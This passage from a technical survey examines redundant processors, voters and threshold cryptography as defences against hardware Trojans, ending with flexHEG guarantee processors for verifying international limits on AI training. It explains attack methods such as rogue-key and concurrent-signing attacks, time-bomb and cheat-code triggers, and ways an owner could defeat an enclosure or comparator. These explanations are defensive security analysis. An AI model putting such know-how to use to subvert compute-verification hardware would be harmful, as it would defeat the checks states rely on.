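The table below gives the results for five components that each fail on one input in 256. It also lists the average overheads that Hamlet and colleagues measured on larger test circuits.

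| Arrangement | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Change in circuit size | Change in clock speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, no vote | 1.9% | – | – |
| Three variants of the circuit, one vote at the end | 0.11% | 0% | 0% |
| Three variants of each component, a vote after each | 0.023% | +65% | −20% |

If only four of the five components have votes and the fifth has a single copy, the attacker's chance rises to 0.41%, nearly four times as high as with one vote at the end.

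The overhead of 0% for three whole circuits is surprising, since three copies should take up about three times the space. Hamlet and colleagues attribute the low figures to the design software, which finds repeated logic and removes it. They stopped it from merging the three circuits completely, but it could still merge parts of them, and a single fault in a merged part can affect more than one variant. Designers of such circuits therefore have to check that the software has not removed the redundancy.

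These probabilities apply to an attacker who is searching for a weakness, but someone who planted a Trojan already knows the input that triggers it. The team's routing model is more useful for this case. In it, data passes through six stages, each with ten alternative units, and the attacker can compromise one unit. If the data takes a single route that the attacker knows, the attack always succeeds.

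Now suppose the data takes three routes and the receiver accepts the majority result. If the designer picks the routes at random, there is a 28% chance at each stage that two of them share a unit. Over six stages, the chance of at least one shared unit is 1 − 0.72⁶, or 86%, and an attacker who knows the routes will choose that unit. If no two routes share a unit, the attack never succeeds. Keeping the routes secret also helps, because an attacker who has to guess succeeds 10% of the time against one route and 2.8% of the time against three random ones.

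Hamlet and colleagues suggest that the stages could also stand for steps in a product's history, such as compilers or testers. Read this way, the model supports checking three processors for common suppliers at every stage. But the model allows only one compromised unit, which is the only reason the attacker never succeeds against separate routes. They justify this limit by arguing that independent suppliers are unlikely to have the same rare flaw, but it excludes a state that can put pressure on two suppliers.

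The Sandia team also wrote software that generates variants automatically, for example by replacing logic gates and then correcting for the change. This is much cheaper than hiring three design teams, and it can disrupt a Trojan that depends on a circuit's timing or power consumption. However, the variants keep the original's logical behaviour, which the team acknowledges includes any Trojan that is part of it. With such a Trojan, all three variants would produce the same wrong output.

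### What the voter does when all three outputs differ

Hamlet and colleagues compared three types of voter that behave differently only when no two outputs match. For example, the three variants might produce 1101, 1110 and 1100 when the correct output is 1100.

- A simple majority voter compares whole outputs. It finds no two alike and stops the device or gives a safe default.
- A bitwise voter takes the majority for each digit separately. In this case it gives 1100, which is correct. It always produces an output, but the result can be one that no variant produced.
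- A "healing" voter, the team's own design, also works digit by digit but accepts the result only if it matches one of the three outputs. Here it gives 1100 too.

The simple voter favours integrity, the bitwise voter favours availability, and the healing voter falls in between. The team tested them on 21 encryption circuits with Trojans. Software had first altered the suspicious parts of each circuit in three different ways, causing occasional errors that the voters were meant to correct. In 100,000 encryptions per circuit, the simple voter passed no wrong results for 14 of the circuits. In the worst case, it stopped 12 times and passed 62 wrong results, while the bitwise voter passed 74.

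Inputs that caused an error in one variant were more likely to cause errors in the others. Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts this pattern for separately written programs, and here it appeared in circuits that software had altered at random.

### The voter as the part everyone must trust

*Software Variants for Hardware Trojan Detection and Resilience in COTS Processors* (Hasan, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) aims to avoid the extra hardware of SAFER PATH by running two differently compiled versions of each piece of a program, one after the other, on the same processor. If the results differ, the processor runs a third version and takes the majority result. A Trojan with a rare trigger will seldom respond to more than one version. In tests on an open processor design, the method detected and corrected most of the Trojans that caused a temporary error.

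This method is cheap and works on chips that people already own, but the suspect processor also compares the results. An attacker who knows the method can design a Trojan that corrupts the comparison. Hasan and colleagues also exclude Trojans that stop the processor, and say that those in its cache may escape detection. A separate voter means that the suspect processor no longer checks its own results, but the protection then depends entirely on the voter.

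Beaumont and colleagues address this by keeping the voter small. It needs no arithmetic unit and hardly any memory, and most of it consists of the same simple circuit repeated many times. An organisation that could not afford to develop a trusted processor might still be able to make a trusted voter, but it would have to make the voter separately from the processors. In both Australian prototypes and in Li and Skadron's system, the voter and the processors were on one programmable chip from Xilinx, an American company. Someone at Xilinx, or at the factory that made the chip, could in principle have altered all of them together.

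A larger circuit is sometimes safer than the smallest possible one. *The Path to Fault- and Intrusion-Resilient Manycore Systems on a Chip* (Shoker, Esteves-Verissimo and Völp, 2023) gives the example of a trusted counter that numbers and authenticates messages, so that a compromised processor cannot send different messages under the same number. The circuit is very simple if it uses ordinary registers, but one flipped bit in the counter can then break the agreement between processors. Error-correcting codes prevent this but make the circuit more complex. Such trusted parts also reduce the number of processors needed to agree on an input from 3m + 1 to 2m + 1 when m of them are compromised, much as signatures do.

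This saving depends on the trusted part never sending false messages. *Hard Shell, Reliable Core* (2025) explains that designers of such hybrid systems assume that trusted components can only crash, while other parts may behave arbitrarily. They accept this assumption because full protection against arbitrary behaviour is complex and needs more resources. If an attacker compromises a trusted component, the lower number of processors is no longer enough.

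A small voter is also easier to verify. Waksman and Sethumadhavan point out that their monitors usually have two input bits and no memory, so an engineer can check every possible case. A one-bit majority voter has three inputs and only eight cases. A voter that compares whole memory requests has too many input combinations to test, but engineers can prove mathematically that its design follows the voting rule. Hamlet and colleagues applied such formal methods to majority voters and comparators. A proof covers only the design, and a factory can still alter the chip, so someone also has to inspect or test samples of the finished chips.

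The remaining option is to use several voters. Lyons and Vanderkulk did this between the stages of their computer, and Shoker and colleagues suggest replicating trusted components that would vote on critical operations. Something still has to combine the voters' decisions, but it can be very simple for a yes-or-no action. Suppose three voters, A, B and C, decide whether a device receives power. An engineer can wire three parallel paths, each with two switches in series: A and B on one path, B and C on another, and A and C on the last. Current flows only if at least two voters close their switches, so one compromised voter cannot turn the device on or keep it off by itself. Everyone must then trust the wiring, but an inspector can test all eight combinations of votes by hand.

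## 2016 to 2021: protecting secrets that every copy can read

Voting does not stop a compromised processor from leaking what it reads. If a device holds a secret key, such as one for signing its reports, every processor in the voting group has a copy, and a Trojan in any of them can leak it. SAFER PATH's bank switching slows such a leak but does not prevent it.

When every processor can read the key, adding processors makes a leak more likely. Suppose each has a 10% chance of containing a Trojan that leaks the key, independently of the others. The chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, with three processors and 41% with five. Extra processors therefore weaken confidentiality, even though they improve integrity by making a wrong majority less likely.

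### Splitting a secret into shares

Cryptographers solve this problem by giving each chip only a share of the secret. Suppose the secret is 42 and all sums keep only their last two digits. Chip A gets a random number, 17, and chip B gets another, 88. Chip C gets 37, because 17 + 88 + 37 = 142, which ends in 42. Together, the shares on A and B reveal nothing about the secret, because C's share could be any number from 0 to 99 and each would give a different secret.

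The chips must also be able to use the secret without reassembling it, or one of them would learn it. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses the term "threshold scheme" for a method in which several parties jointly carry out an operation, such as signing, while the key stays divided among them.

In *A Touch of Evil*, Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017) applied this to hardware Trojans. They built Myst, a hardware security module (a device that stores keys and uses them on behalf of other computers). They considered the earlier designs by Beaumont and colleagues to be of very limited practical use, because repeating the computation on every processor does not protect secrets.

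Myst is designed to withstand an attacker who can alter some but not all of the chips, make the altered chips work together, and read or change any message between chips. The chips therefore sign their messages and encrypt the confidential ones. The circuit that routes the messages may also be malicious, so Myst has no trusted voter. It depends on honest software, which is the same on every chip, and on an operator who chooses chips from separate supply chains. An attacker who takes over a computer authorised to use Myst can get anything signed, but cannot extract the key.

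### Generating a key that no chip knows

Myst uses elliptic-curve cryptography. The private key is a number x, and the public key is x·G, where G is a fixed public point on a curve and x·G means G added to itself x times. Anyone can compute x·G from x, but the method is secure only if nobody can work back from x·G to x.

To create a key together, the chips do the following:

1. Each chip picks a random secret number xᵢ, its share of the private key, and computes Yᵢ = xᵢ·G, its share of the public key.
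2. Each chip sends the others a hash of Yᵢ, a short fingerprint that commits it to this value without revealing it.
3. When every chip has all the hashes, the chips send one another the Yᵢ themselves.
4. Each chip checks every Yᵢ against its hash and stops if one doesn't match.
5. Each chip adds up the Yᵢ to get the public key, Y.

The private key is the sum of all the xᵢ, but no chip ever calculates it.

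Without the hashes, the last chip to send its share could choose the key for the whole group. Suppose the public shares are ordinary numbers, and chip A sends 30 and chip B sends 45. Chip C privately makes a complete key pair whose public key is 20, then sends 20 − 30 − 45 = −55 as its share. The shares add up to 20, so the group adopts a public key whose private key C already knows. In *SHINE*, Dufka, Sedlacek and Svenda call this a "rogue-key attack". The hashes prevent it by making C commit to its share before it learns the other two.

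### Decrypting and signing with shares

To encrypt a message M for the group, a sender picks a random number r and sends two values, C₁ = r·G and C₂ = M + r·Y. Each chip uses its own share xᵢ to compute −xᵢ·C₁ and returns the result. The computer that requested the decryption adds all these results to C₂. They sum to −r·Y, which cancels the r·Y in C₂ and leaves M. The shares never leave the uncompromised chips.

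Myst signs with a variant of the Schnorr signature, which also works by addition. Each chip contributes:

rᵢ − xᵢe

Here rᵢ is a random number that the chip must use only once, and e is a number that depends on the message and on public values derived from all the rᵢ. The sum of the contributions is a single signature that anyone can check with the public key Y. If a chip used the same rᵢ with e = 3 and again with e = 5, its two contributions would differ by 2xᵢ, which would reveal its share xᵢ.

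One uncompromised chip is enough for secrecy, even if all the others collude, because the key is useless without that chip's share. A majority vote needs more than half of the processors to be sound because each processor supplies a complete answer, and two matching wrong answers outvote a right one. Each Myst chip supplies only part of an answer, and if one sends a wrong part, the signature fails verification. Decryption has no built-in check, so Mavroudis and colleagues suggest an extension in which each chip also proves that it calculated its part correctly.

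However, the signing method had a flaw. To save time, the chips sent out public values for many rᵢ in advance. In 2019, Drijvers, Edalatnejad and colleagues analysed a family of similar schemes in *On the Security of Two-Round Multi-Signatures*. Dufka and colleagues report that the resulting attack also works against Myst's advance values. An attacker who can run many signing sessions at once can combine the honest chips' contributions to approved messages into a signature on a message they never approved. Myst's published security proof did not rule this out because it covers only a small, fixed number of signatures.

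The flaw was in the protocol, so every chip would have had it even if none contained a Trojan. Dufka and colleagues, including Petr Svenda from the Myst team, published a repair in 2022. The chips still prepare their values in advance, but they encrypt them and release the decryption key for only one value at a time. In tests on five types of smartcard, signing took about 700 milliseconds on average, and the repair added at most 45 milliseconds.

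### The estimate 1 − pᵏ

If each of k chips is compromised with probability p, Mavroudis and colleagues estimate the chance that the key is safe as:

1 − pᵏ

With p = 10% and three chips, this is 1 − 0.001, or 99.9%. The table compares an attacker's chance of getting the key when each chip has a copy with the chance when each chip has a share.

| Chips | A copy in each chip | A share in each chip |
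|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.001% |

The formula assumes that chips are compromised independently. If 5% of compromises affect all the chips at once (a beta factor of 5%), the risk with three shares is about 0.6% instead of 0.1%, and adding chips cannot bring it below 0.5%. Mavroudis and colleagues acknowledge that buyers of commercial chips cannot easily estimate p, because they know little about how the chips were made.

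The key stays safe even if every chip is compromised, as long as the attackers do not all cooperate. For example, three rival states could each supply a chip that leaks its share of the key to the state that supplied it, and none would learn the key unless all three pooled their shares.

### The 120-chip prototype

The prototype is a circuit board with 120 smartcard chips in 40 groups of three. Each group has one chip from each of three manufacturers. The many chips make the board faster but do not make a key safer, since three shares are still enough to reconstruct it.

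A decryption took 119 milliseconds and a signature about 517. Neither time rose by more than 1% as the groups grew from one chip to ten, because the chips work in parallel. Generating a key took 303 milliseconds longer with three chips than with one, and each further chip added about 90 milliseconds. With all 40 groups running, the board performed 315 decryptions or 77 signatures a second.

The 1% figure refers to waiting time. Three chips still do the work of one, so a buyer needs three times as many chips to produce the same number of signatures. The signing time also excludes the 169 milliseconds per signature spent preparing the advance values.

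### When one chip refuses to take part

Every chip in a Myst group must contribute to a joint operation, so a single chip that withholds its share can stop it. The other chips cannot make up for the missing share, because if they could, they could also steal the key.

Spare groups help if a chip wears out. The members of one group can pass their key shares to a second group, which can then use the same public key. Each member must split its share among all the new chips. If it copied its share to a single new chip instead, an attacker could complete the key by combining a share from one group with the missing shares from the other. Spare groups do not help against a malicious manufacturer, because all 40 groups contain its chips and it can stop them all.

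Other schemes let any k of n chips use the key. If any two of three chips can use it, the device keeps working when one does not respond, but two compromised chips can steal the key. Mavroudis and colleagues required every chip because an operator can notice and replace a chip that does not respond, whereas a leak may go unnoticed.

### Using tests to limit what a Trojan can do

Myst depends on finding several independent manufacturers. A year earlier, *Private Circuits III* (Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert, 2016) had described a method that can work even if one malicious manufacturer makes all the untrusted chips. It combines secret sharing with tests before use.

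The method covers Trojans that rely only on a chip's ordinary inputs and outputs. These include Trojans triggered by a counter (a "time bomb") or by a secret code in the data (a "cheat code"), the two triggers that Waksman and Sethumadhavan describe. The method does not cover Trojans that receive their trigger or leak secrets through physical effects such as radio signals.

*Implementing Trojan-Resilient Hardware from (Mostly) Untrusted Components Designed by Colluding Manufacturers* (Bronchain, Dassy and colleagues, 2018) describes a scheme in which a small trusted circuit, the master, splits each input into random shares and sends them to a group of three chips, which compute the result together without learning the input. If an attacker hides a cheat code in the input, the code does not reach the Trojan, because each chip receives only random-looking numbers.

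To protect against time bombs, a trusted tester runs each group a random number of times, between 1 and t, and checks the results. The device then uses the group at most n times, where n is much smaller than t. The manufacturer has to set the time bomb's counter without knowing the number of tests. If the counter runs out during testing, the tester catches it, and if it runs out after the n uses, the device is no longer using the group. The chance that it runs out during use is at most n/t, which is one in a thousand for a thousand uses and up to a million tests.

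To reduce the chance further, the master sends the same job to m groups and takes the majority result. Each group has had a different number of tests, so time bombs set to the same count go off at different moments, unlike in lock-step. The chance of a wrong result during the n uses is at most:

(4n/t)^(m/2), with m/2 rounded up

With five groups and the same n and t, this is 0.004³, or about one in 16 million. The working groups also outvote any that stop, so the method protects availability, which Myst does not.

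Bronchain and colleagues built one such group from programmable chips on a $120 board. It encrypted data with AES at about 2.4 megabits a second. They calculated that, after a week of testing, a device with faster connections and 13 groups could encrypt one gigabit with less than a 2⁻⁸⁹ chance of a wrong output. The guarantee covers only that gigabit, which would take about half a minute to encrypt at the speeds they projected.

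The master in this design would need the equivalent of 337 simple logic gates, compared with 2,400 for a very compact AES circuit, so it is much easier to inspect than the circuits it protects. Bronchain and colleagues point out that Myst needs at least one whole chip to be sound, which is far more circuitry to trust. But Myst can run indefinitely, and its secrecy also survives Trojans that leak by radio, as long as at least one chip doesn't leak. If a single manufacturer made all the chips in a Private Circuits III device, such Trojans could leak every share.

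Dziembowski and colleagues corrected an error in the statement of their first theorem in 2020, two years after Bronchain and colleagues published these figures.

### Plain copies without secret sharing

In *Trojan-Resilience without Cryptography* (2021), Chakraborty, Dziembowski and colleagues asked how much protection is possible if the chips only do their ordinary job and the master only compares their outputs. Such a scheme would work with existing chips.

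Testing a single chip is not enough, because a time bomb can go off after the tests are over. With two chips, a tester can run the first a random number of times and leave the second untested. Their counters are then out of step, so when one time bomb goes off, the outputs differ and the master stops. But if both chips always receive the same inputs, a cheat code reaches both at once, and from then on they can give the same wrong answers.

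The solution is to vary which chips receive each input. Suppose a cheat code reaches chips 1 and 2, and both start to misbehave. A coin toss later pairs chip 1 with chip 3, which has not received the code, so their outputs differ and the master stops. Chakraborty and colleagues proved that this works in a design with 12 copies. If the tester runs up to T tests on each chip it tests, the master will almost certainly catch a Trojan that corrupts much more than one output in T.

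No scheme of this simple kind can do much better. A Trojan that misbehaves on one random input in a million has about a 37% chance of passing a million tests. Chakraborty and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that two copies are enough if the master sends most inputs to just one, chosen at random, and occasionally compares both.

The proof assumes that each output depends only on the current input, and that the inputs are random and unrelated to one another. The master stops when it detects a mismatch, so an attacker can still disable the device. The scheme also does not keep keys secret, because a single wrong output of 128 bits is long enough to contain an entire AES key. Even one wrong output in a million can therefore be too many. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest combining the outputs of three such devices with separate keys, so that a leak would require all three to be wrong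 at once, but they do not prove that this is secure.

### Which jobs can be split

Designers can split signing, decryption and key storage with little overhead when the calculation mainly adds up contributions from each share, as it does in Myst. Chips can also easily produce random numbers jointly, because the result is unpredictable as long as at least one chip's contribution is. This protects against faulty random number generators in individual chips. Mavroudis and colleagues cite a study in which researchers were able to break 184 keys belonging to Taiwanese citizens because some smartcards had this fault.

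Standards for this kind of cryptography are in development. In January 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited public submissions covering signing, encryption and key generation. Researchers presented 24 previews in September and October, according to NIST.

General programs are much harder to split. In the method that Bronchain and colleagues used, chips can add shared numbers without communicating, but they have to exchange data for every multiplication. Each chip has to send 3,200 bits to another to encrypt one 128-bit block with AES. An ordinary program may also do one thing when a number is zero and another when it is not, and a chip with only a share of that number cannot determine which case applies. The chips have to compute both branches, or test the number jointly and reveal the outcome. They also have to hide which memory addresses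 they use, since these can depend on the secret.

A more practical design would split only the key and use ordinary voting for the rest of the program. Joint signing could then replace part of the voter's function. If each processor checks a report before helping to sign it, nobody can produce a valid signature without the required number of processors, and anyone with the public key can verify the signature. Myst's chips, by contrast, check only whether the request comes from an authorised computer. The processors would still have to read the data behind the report, so a Trojan in any one of them could leak that data, though not the key.

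## 2024 to 2026: redundant guarantee processors for AI chips

In 2024, researchers began to propose using redundant processors to check how people use AI accelerators. The owners of the accelerators and the people who want the checks may belong to rival states, so neither side would trust a processor the other had made.

### Why one supplier is not enough

Suppose two states agree not to train AI models above a certain size. Each wants proof that the other is complying, but neither wants to reveal its models, data or code. A third party that both trusted could inspect the data centres and report only whether each state complied. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, consider such a party extremely difficult to find among today's major powers, and propose using special hardware instead. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through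 Hardware Based Verification*, write that current AI technology offers no trustworthy way to verify its use while preserving privacy, and that policymakers therefore have to choose between giving up oversight and making it intrusive.

The owner of the accelerators fears that the checking hardware might contain a hidden circuit that copies its secrets or switches its chips off, while the state that relies on the hardware's reports fears a circuit that signs false ones. Whichever state makes the hardware could build in a backdoor against the other.

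Publishing the design does not remove all suspicion. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the example of two US encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Anyone could read them, but people have still suspected the National Security Agency of putting subtle weaknesses into both.

### The flexHEG design

The hardware that Petrie, Aarne and their colleagues propose is called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. David Dalrymple developed the original concept, and ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, commissioned a three-part report on it that appeared in April 2025. The design has three main elements:

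- **Guarantee processor.** This small processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world. It can read the data and instructions that pass through, sign statements about them, and block what the rules forbid.
- **Secure enclosure.** A casing around both chips detects tampering. It can respond by erasing secret keys or by permanently disabling the accelerator.
- **Update process.** The guarantee processor accepts new rules only if enough authorised parties have signed them.

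For example, a guarantee processor can count the operations that go into each intermediate result of a training run. It passes the count on with the result, and the next guarantee processor adds its own. At the end, the device can certify that the run used fewer operations than the limit, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model.

A device might have to install an update every three months to keep working. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) suggests that owners could always return to a basic set of rules, such as a limit on how many chips can work together, so that states can't use these updates to impose ever stricter rules.

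States or other parties approve an update by a k-of-n vote, which is separate from any vote among processors. Redundant processors cannot stop a malicious update, because they all run it. Owners could instead inspect the firmware, which would be open source, and compile it themselves.

### Processors from several manufacturers

Petrie and Aarne wrote the second part of the 2025 report, which deals with technical options. They list three ways to increase trust that nobody has put a backdoor into the guarantee processor:

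- publish the design, and compare it with scans of randomly selected chips;
- run some or all of the checks on FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture;
- buy guarantee processors from different manufacturers, run the same instructions on all of them, and compare their outputs inside the device.

Petrie and Aarne compare the last option to the lock-step cores used in functional safety. If one of three processors has a backdoor and approves a training run above the agreed limit, the other two outvote it. In a footnote, Petrie and Aarne warn that a single compromised processor might also be able to sabotage the use of the chip.

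Their report gives the voting rule as "¾ voting" among three processors, which is probably a misprint for ⅔, an ordinary two-of-three majority. Taken literally, ¾ would require all three to agree, since three-quarters of three is 2.25. The 2024 report by Petrie and colleagues contains the same sentence with ⅔ instead of ¾. It also includes the question of whether there are good reasons not to use three redundant FPGAs "with a ⅔ voting scheme".

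The choice between a two-of-three rule and a unanimous rule would matter to rival states. Suppose one processor comes from state A, one from state B and one from a neutral country. Under a two-of-three rule, A and the neutral country can together approve an action that B's processor rejects, so B has to trust the neutral country. A unanimous rule removes that need but lets any one of the three block every action.

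A real three-quarters rule would need a fourth processor. If three of the four must agree, an attacker must control three processors to force a wrong action, compared with two under a two-of-three rule. Blocking a correct action takes two processors under either rule.

### One processor from each bloc

In the third part of the report, on international uses, Aarne and Petrie describe a version for two rival blocs. Each bloc designs and manufactures its own guarantee processor to a shared specification, and everything passes through both. They suggest that the device could lock down if the two processors' outputs differ.

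This is a two-of-two rule with a comparator. Suppose bloc A puts a backdoor into its processor so that it will certify an illegal training run as legal. Bloc B's processor counts the operations correctly and produces a different certificate, so the false one never leaves the device. B cannot secretly relax the rules for its own data centres either, because A's processor would produce a different certificate. Each bloc has to trust only its own processor, the comparator, and the enclosure around them.

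An owner who could open the enclosure unnoticed could rewire the comparing circuit so that it used only one processor's output. Aarne and Petrie therefore require an enclosure that both blocs trust. If the blocs cannot agree on one, each could make its own, and one could be placed inside the other. An attacker from bloc A might know how to open A's enclosure but would still have to get through B's.

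Two enclosures make cooling harder. NVIDIA's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. Petrie and colleagues calculated in a 2024 report that, for a 700-watt chip, a copper wall 2 centimetres thick would make the chip about 42 °C hotter than the outside of the wall. A second wall would add about 42 °C more. Designers could instead run coolant through the walls or use a heat exchanger at the boundary, but each opening gives an attacker another place to try to break in.

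Even two layers of physical protection may not stop a state. Petrie and Aarne write that IBM and Private Machines sell devices with the highest US government rating for physical security, and that nobody has publicly broken the current ones. But they think nation-state attackers can probably get into the best enclosures available today. They could not estimate the cost of breaking into each device, which matters because a large secret training run would need many devices.

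As in any voting group, each processor can still leak the data it reads through channels the comparator does not check. A Trojan in B's processor could reveal A's model through timing, for example by answering slightly early for a 0 and slightly late for a 1. If the device waits for both processors before it sends anything, an outside observer may be able to read these delays.

### Countries outside both blocs

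A country in neither bloc could also use such devices without making its own processor. A backdoor in one bloc's processor does not work unless the other bloc's processor acts the same way. Aarne and Petrie conclude that outside countries could trust the design as long as they trust the blocs not to collude.

This assumption is reasonable when the blocs are checking each other, because each wants to catch the other cheating, but it is weaker when both have an interest in restricting everyone else. One proposed use of flexHEG is to keep malicious actors from getting powerful AI by limiting where chips can operate. Two leading powers might agree to use the same mechanism against a third country.

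Adding a processor from the third country would not solve this under a two-of-three rule, because the two blocs would still have a majority. The third country would need a rule that all three processors must agree. If every country asked for the same protection, each device would need a processor from every country, and any one of those processors could stop the device.

### Making two different processors agree

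Aarne and Petrie's report omits the technical details of combining the processors. Processors from different makers would differ in timing, but the device could wait for every processor's decision, as the 2013 Australian prototype waited for every request. The device would need to compare only what leaves it or controls the accelerator.

Comparing decisions would also allow more diverse processors. The version by Petrie and Aarne runs the same instructions on every processor, so the processors need a common instruction set. The two-bloc version requires only a common specification, so each bloc could use its own instruction set and compiler as long as the decisions matched.

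Clocks and random number generators are harder to make redundant. A guarantee processor needs a reliable clock for rules that depend on time, and a secure random number generator for encryption. If each processor uses its own, two uncompromised processors can put different times on a report or choose different encryption keys, and their outputs will not match. If they share one clock and one generator, both blocs have to trust those parts too.

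To generate random numbers, the processors could commit to their contributions with hashes and then add them up, as Myst's chips do for keys. To agree on the time, they could compare clocks, continue only if the readings differed by less than, say, a second, and then both use the same reading.

Signed reports need no comparator if each processor signs with its own key and a report counts only when it carries both signatures. Bloc A would check the signature from its own processor and would not have to trust the circuit between the two processors. Switching on the accelerator still requires a physical mechanism to combine the processors' decisions, but if both must agree, this can be as simple as two switches in series.

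### Why duplicate the checker and not the accelerator

A distrustful buyer could in principle run the AI work itself on accelerators from several makers and compare the results, but this would be extremely expensive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one NVIDIA H100 accelerator costs about $30,000 and that replacing four million of them would cost $120 billion. Buying a second accelerator for every existing one would cost about as much.

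For the two-bloc design, Aarne and Petrie give an example in which security costs rise from 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip. On a $30,000 accelerator, that is an increase from $1,500 to $3,000, or an extra $6 billion for four million accelerators. The percentages are illustrative and do not come from a measured design. Elsewhere, Petrie and Aarne guess that a cost increase becomes a significant burden at 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, at 5% if regulations require the hardware, and at 20% if it has high-level political support. By these guesses, 10% would be too much for a company that adopts the system voluntarily but acceptable to states that badly want an agreement.

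This largely answers the objection that Waksman and Sethumadhavan raised in 2010, that several processors cost too much and run too slowly. A slow checker need not slow the accelerator much if it only counts operations and signs reports, but it does if all the data has to pass through it. The connections of an H100 carry up to 900 gigabytes a second, and Petrie and colleagues estimated in a 2024 report that encrypting all of this would take about 3% of the accelerator's computing power. Two guarantee processors that each encrypted the whole stream would need twice that.

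Some checks also need a fairly powerful processor. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units in an NVIDIA Blackwell accelerator. Three such processors would need about 1.6% of the accelerator's computing power. This is little compared with two extra accelerators, but it is a lot for a chip that people are supposed to inspect. Even 1/192 of the older H100's power is about ten trillion simple operations a second, while the processors in the Australian voting prototypes ran at no more than about 100 million cycles a second. A designer might therefore triplicate only the part that makes decisions and signs reports, and leave the heavy arithmetic to a single larger unit.

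Results from different accelerators may also differ even if no chip is compromised. Computers store most numbers in AI models in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after each step. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. Accelerators divide long sums among many circuits, and different designs add the parts in different orders.

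A voter that requires exact matches would reject many honest results, but accepting small differences requires a threshold. The engineers of the F-16 found such a threshold hard to set, and an attacker can try to cheat within it. Baker and colleagues suggest checking for "approximate consistency" when the same test runs on several kinds of hardware. Imitating one chip in software on another would allow exact matching, but an expert they interviewed warned that this takes around 10,000 times as much computation as running the original. The guarantee processor avoids most of this difficulty because it counts, compares and signs using whole numbers, which give the same result on every correct processor.

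Inspectors can still use redundancy on the AI work itself if they check only a sample. Baker and colleagues describe a method in which trusted chips repeat randomly chosen segments of a training run and compare the results with the owner's claims. If the owner has falsified a share f of the segments and the inspectors repeat s of them, the chance of catching at least one false segment is:

1 − (1 − f)ˢ

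If 1% of segments are falsified, 300 checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one. This assumes that repeating a falsified segment always reveals the fraud. Baker and colleagues warn that an owner may be able to construct false results that pass this test, so inspectors would need other tests too.

### Auditing one processor instead

The main alternative to several processors is one open design that everybody can inspect. Baker and colleagues explain what this involves if neither the designer nor the factory is trustworthy:

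1. Reviewers look for backdoors and mistakes in the published design. They can prove mathematically that parts of a small design behave as specified.
2. Inspectors choose finished chips at random and remove their layers one at a time.
3. They photograph each layer with an electron microscope and check it against the published layout.
4. They also check that this layout corresponds to the circuit that the reviewers approved.

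Inspecting a modern chip is slow because it can have up to 100 layers, with details a few nanometres across. Inspectors can speed this up by stripping many copies of the chip, each down to a different layer, or by scanning only the part that performs the checks. A small guarantee processor is also easier to inspect because its makers can use older technology with larger details.

The scan destroys the chip, so inspectors can't scan a processor that will go into a device and have to rely on samples. The formula for repeated training segments also applies to this sampling. If one chip in ten has a Trojan, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one. If only one in a thousand has a Trojan, inspectors need a sample of more than 3,000 for the same chance. Sampling therefore works better against a state that wants to hide a huge training run, which would need many altered devices,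 than against a spy, who may need only one.

Some Trojans are also hard to see, such as those that change only the chemistry of existing transistors. Baker and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that carefully removing a chip's layers could reveal even Trojans that use analogue effects. Software that searches for Trojans automatically, like the method in *TrojanLoC*, can help reviewers check the design files, but it cannot find changes the factory makes later.

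Auditing and redundancy each protect against Trojans that the other can miss. A scan can find a Trojan in a core that several manufacturers have licensed, which a vote would miss, while a vote can stop a Trojan in one of the many chips that nobody scanned. Suppose that after an audit, one in every thousand processors from each of three makers is still altered, and each device combines one randomly chosen processor from each maker. Only about three devices in a million would then contain two or more altered processors. The selection must be random because an attacker who could choose the combinations would put altered processors together. If two makers have altered all their chips, the vote fails and only the audit can help.

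FPGAs make some attacks harder without requiring a second manufacturer. The factory makes a chip with a regular grid of identical blocks, and the user decides later what each block will do, so someone at the factory does not know which blocks will be used to approve or refuse a training run. Petrie and Aarne add that owners can use different configurations with the same function, so that a Trojan aimed at one is unlikely to work on another. The regular structure may also make physical changes easier to spot. But an FPGA is usually slower and larger than a fixed chip with the same function, and a Trojan in the circuit that loads the configuration could affect every version.

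### Designing together, or for each other

Rival states could also design the hardware together. Aarne and Petrie describe a process in which each participant has to justify its choices to the others. If one side insists on a strange constant or an unnecessary connection, the others can ask for an alternative. This makes it harder to introduce a subtle backdoor than if outsiders only inspected the finished design.

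A joint project could build on existing work. Aarne and Petrie mention the security chip designs OpenTitan and Caliptra, and seL4, an operating system core that researchers have mathematically proved correct. They are more sceptical of commercial security hardware, because its makers work under time pressure and design for less capable attackers, and buyers often cannot judge how secure a chip is. Baker and colleagues found a poor record even among specialised security chips. One expert told them that researchers had broken the guarantees of every hardware security module they had obtained.

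People can check the logic of a guarantee processor after someone else has designed it, because mathematical proof works well for digital circuits. There is no comparable way to prove that an enclosure will resist every drill, probe and laser. Aarne and Petrie therefore think the states may need to collaborate closely on the enclosure even if they adapt an existing processor.

Each bloc could also design the enclosure that guards the other's chips. Each would then have every reason to build an enclosure that the other cannot open. Aarne and Petrie do not recommend this arrangement for the guarantee processor, because one bloc could hide a flaw in the processor and use it to restrict the other's chips.

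### Keeping the checking hardware under joint guard

States may not need redundant processors if they can control who operates the hardware. Baker and colleagues describe a small "trusted cluster" for checking another state's AI work. The inspecting state buys the computers from suppliers it already trusts and operates them. The inspected state controls the room around them. It blocks wires and radio signals, searches people when they leave, and limits the output to an agreed amount of information, perhaps only "pass" or "fail".

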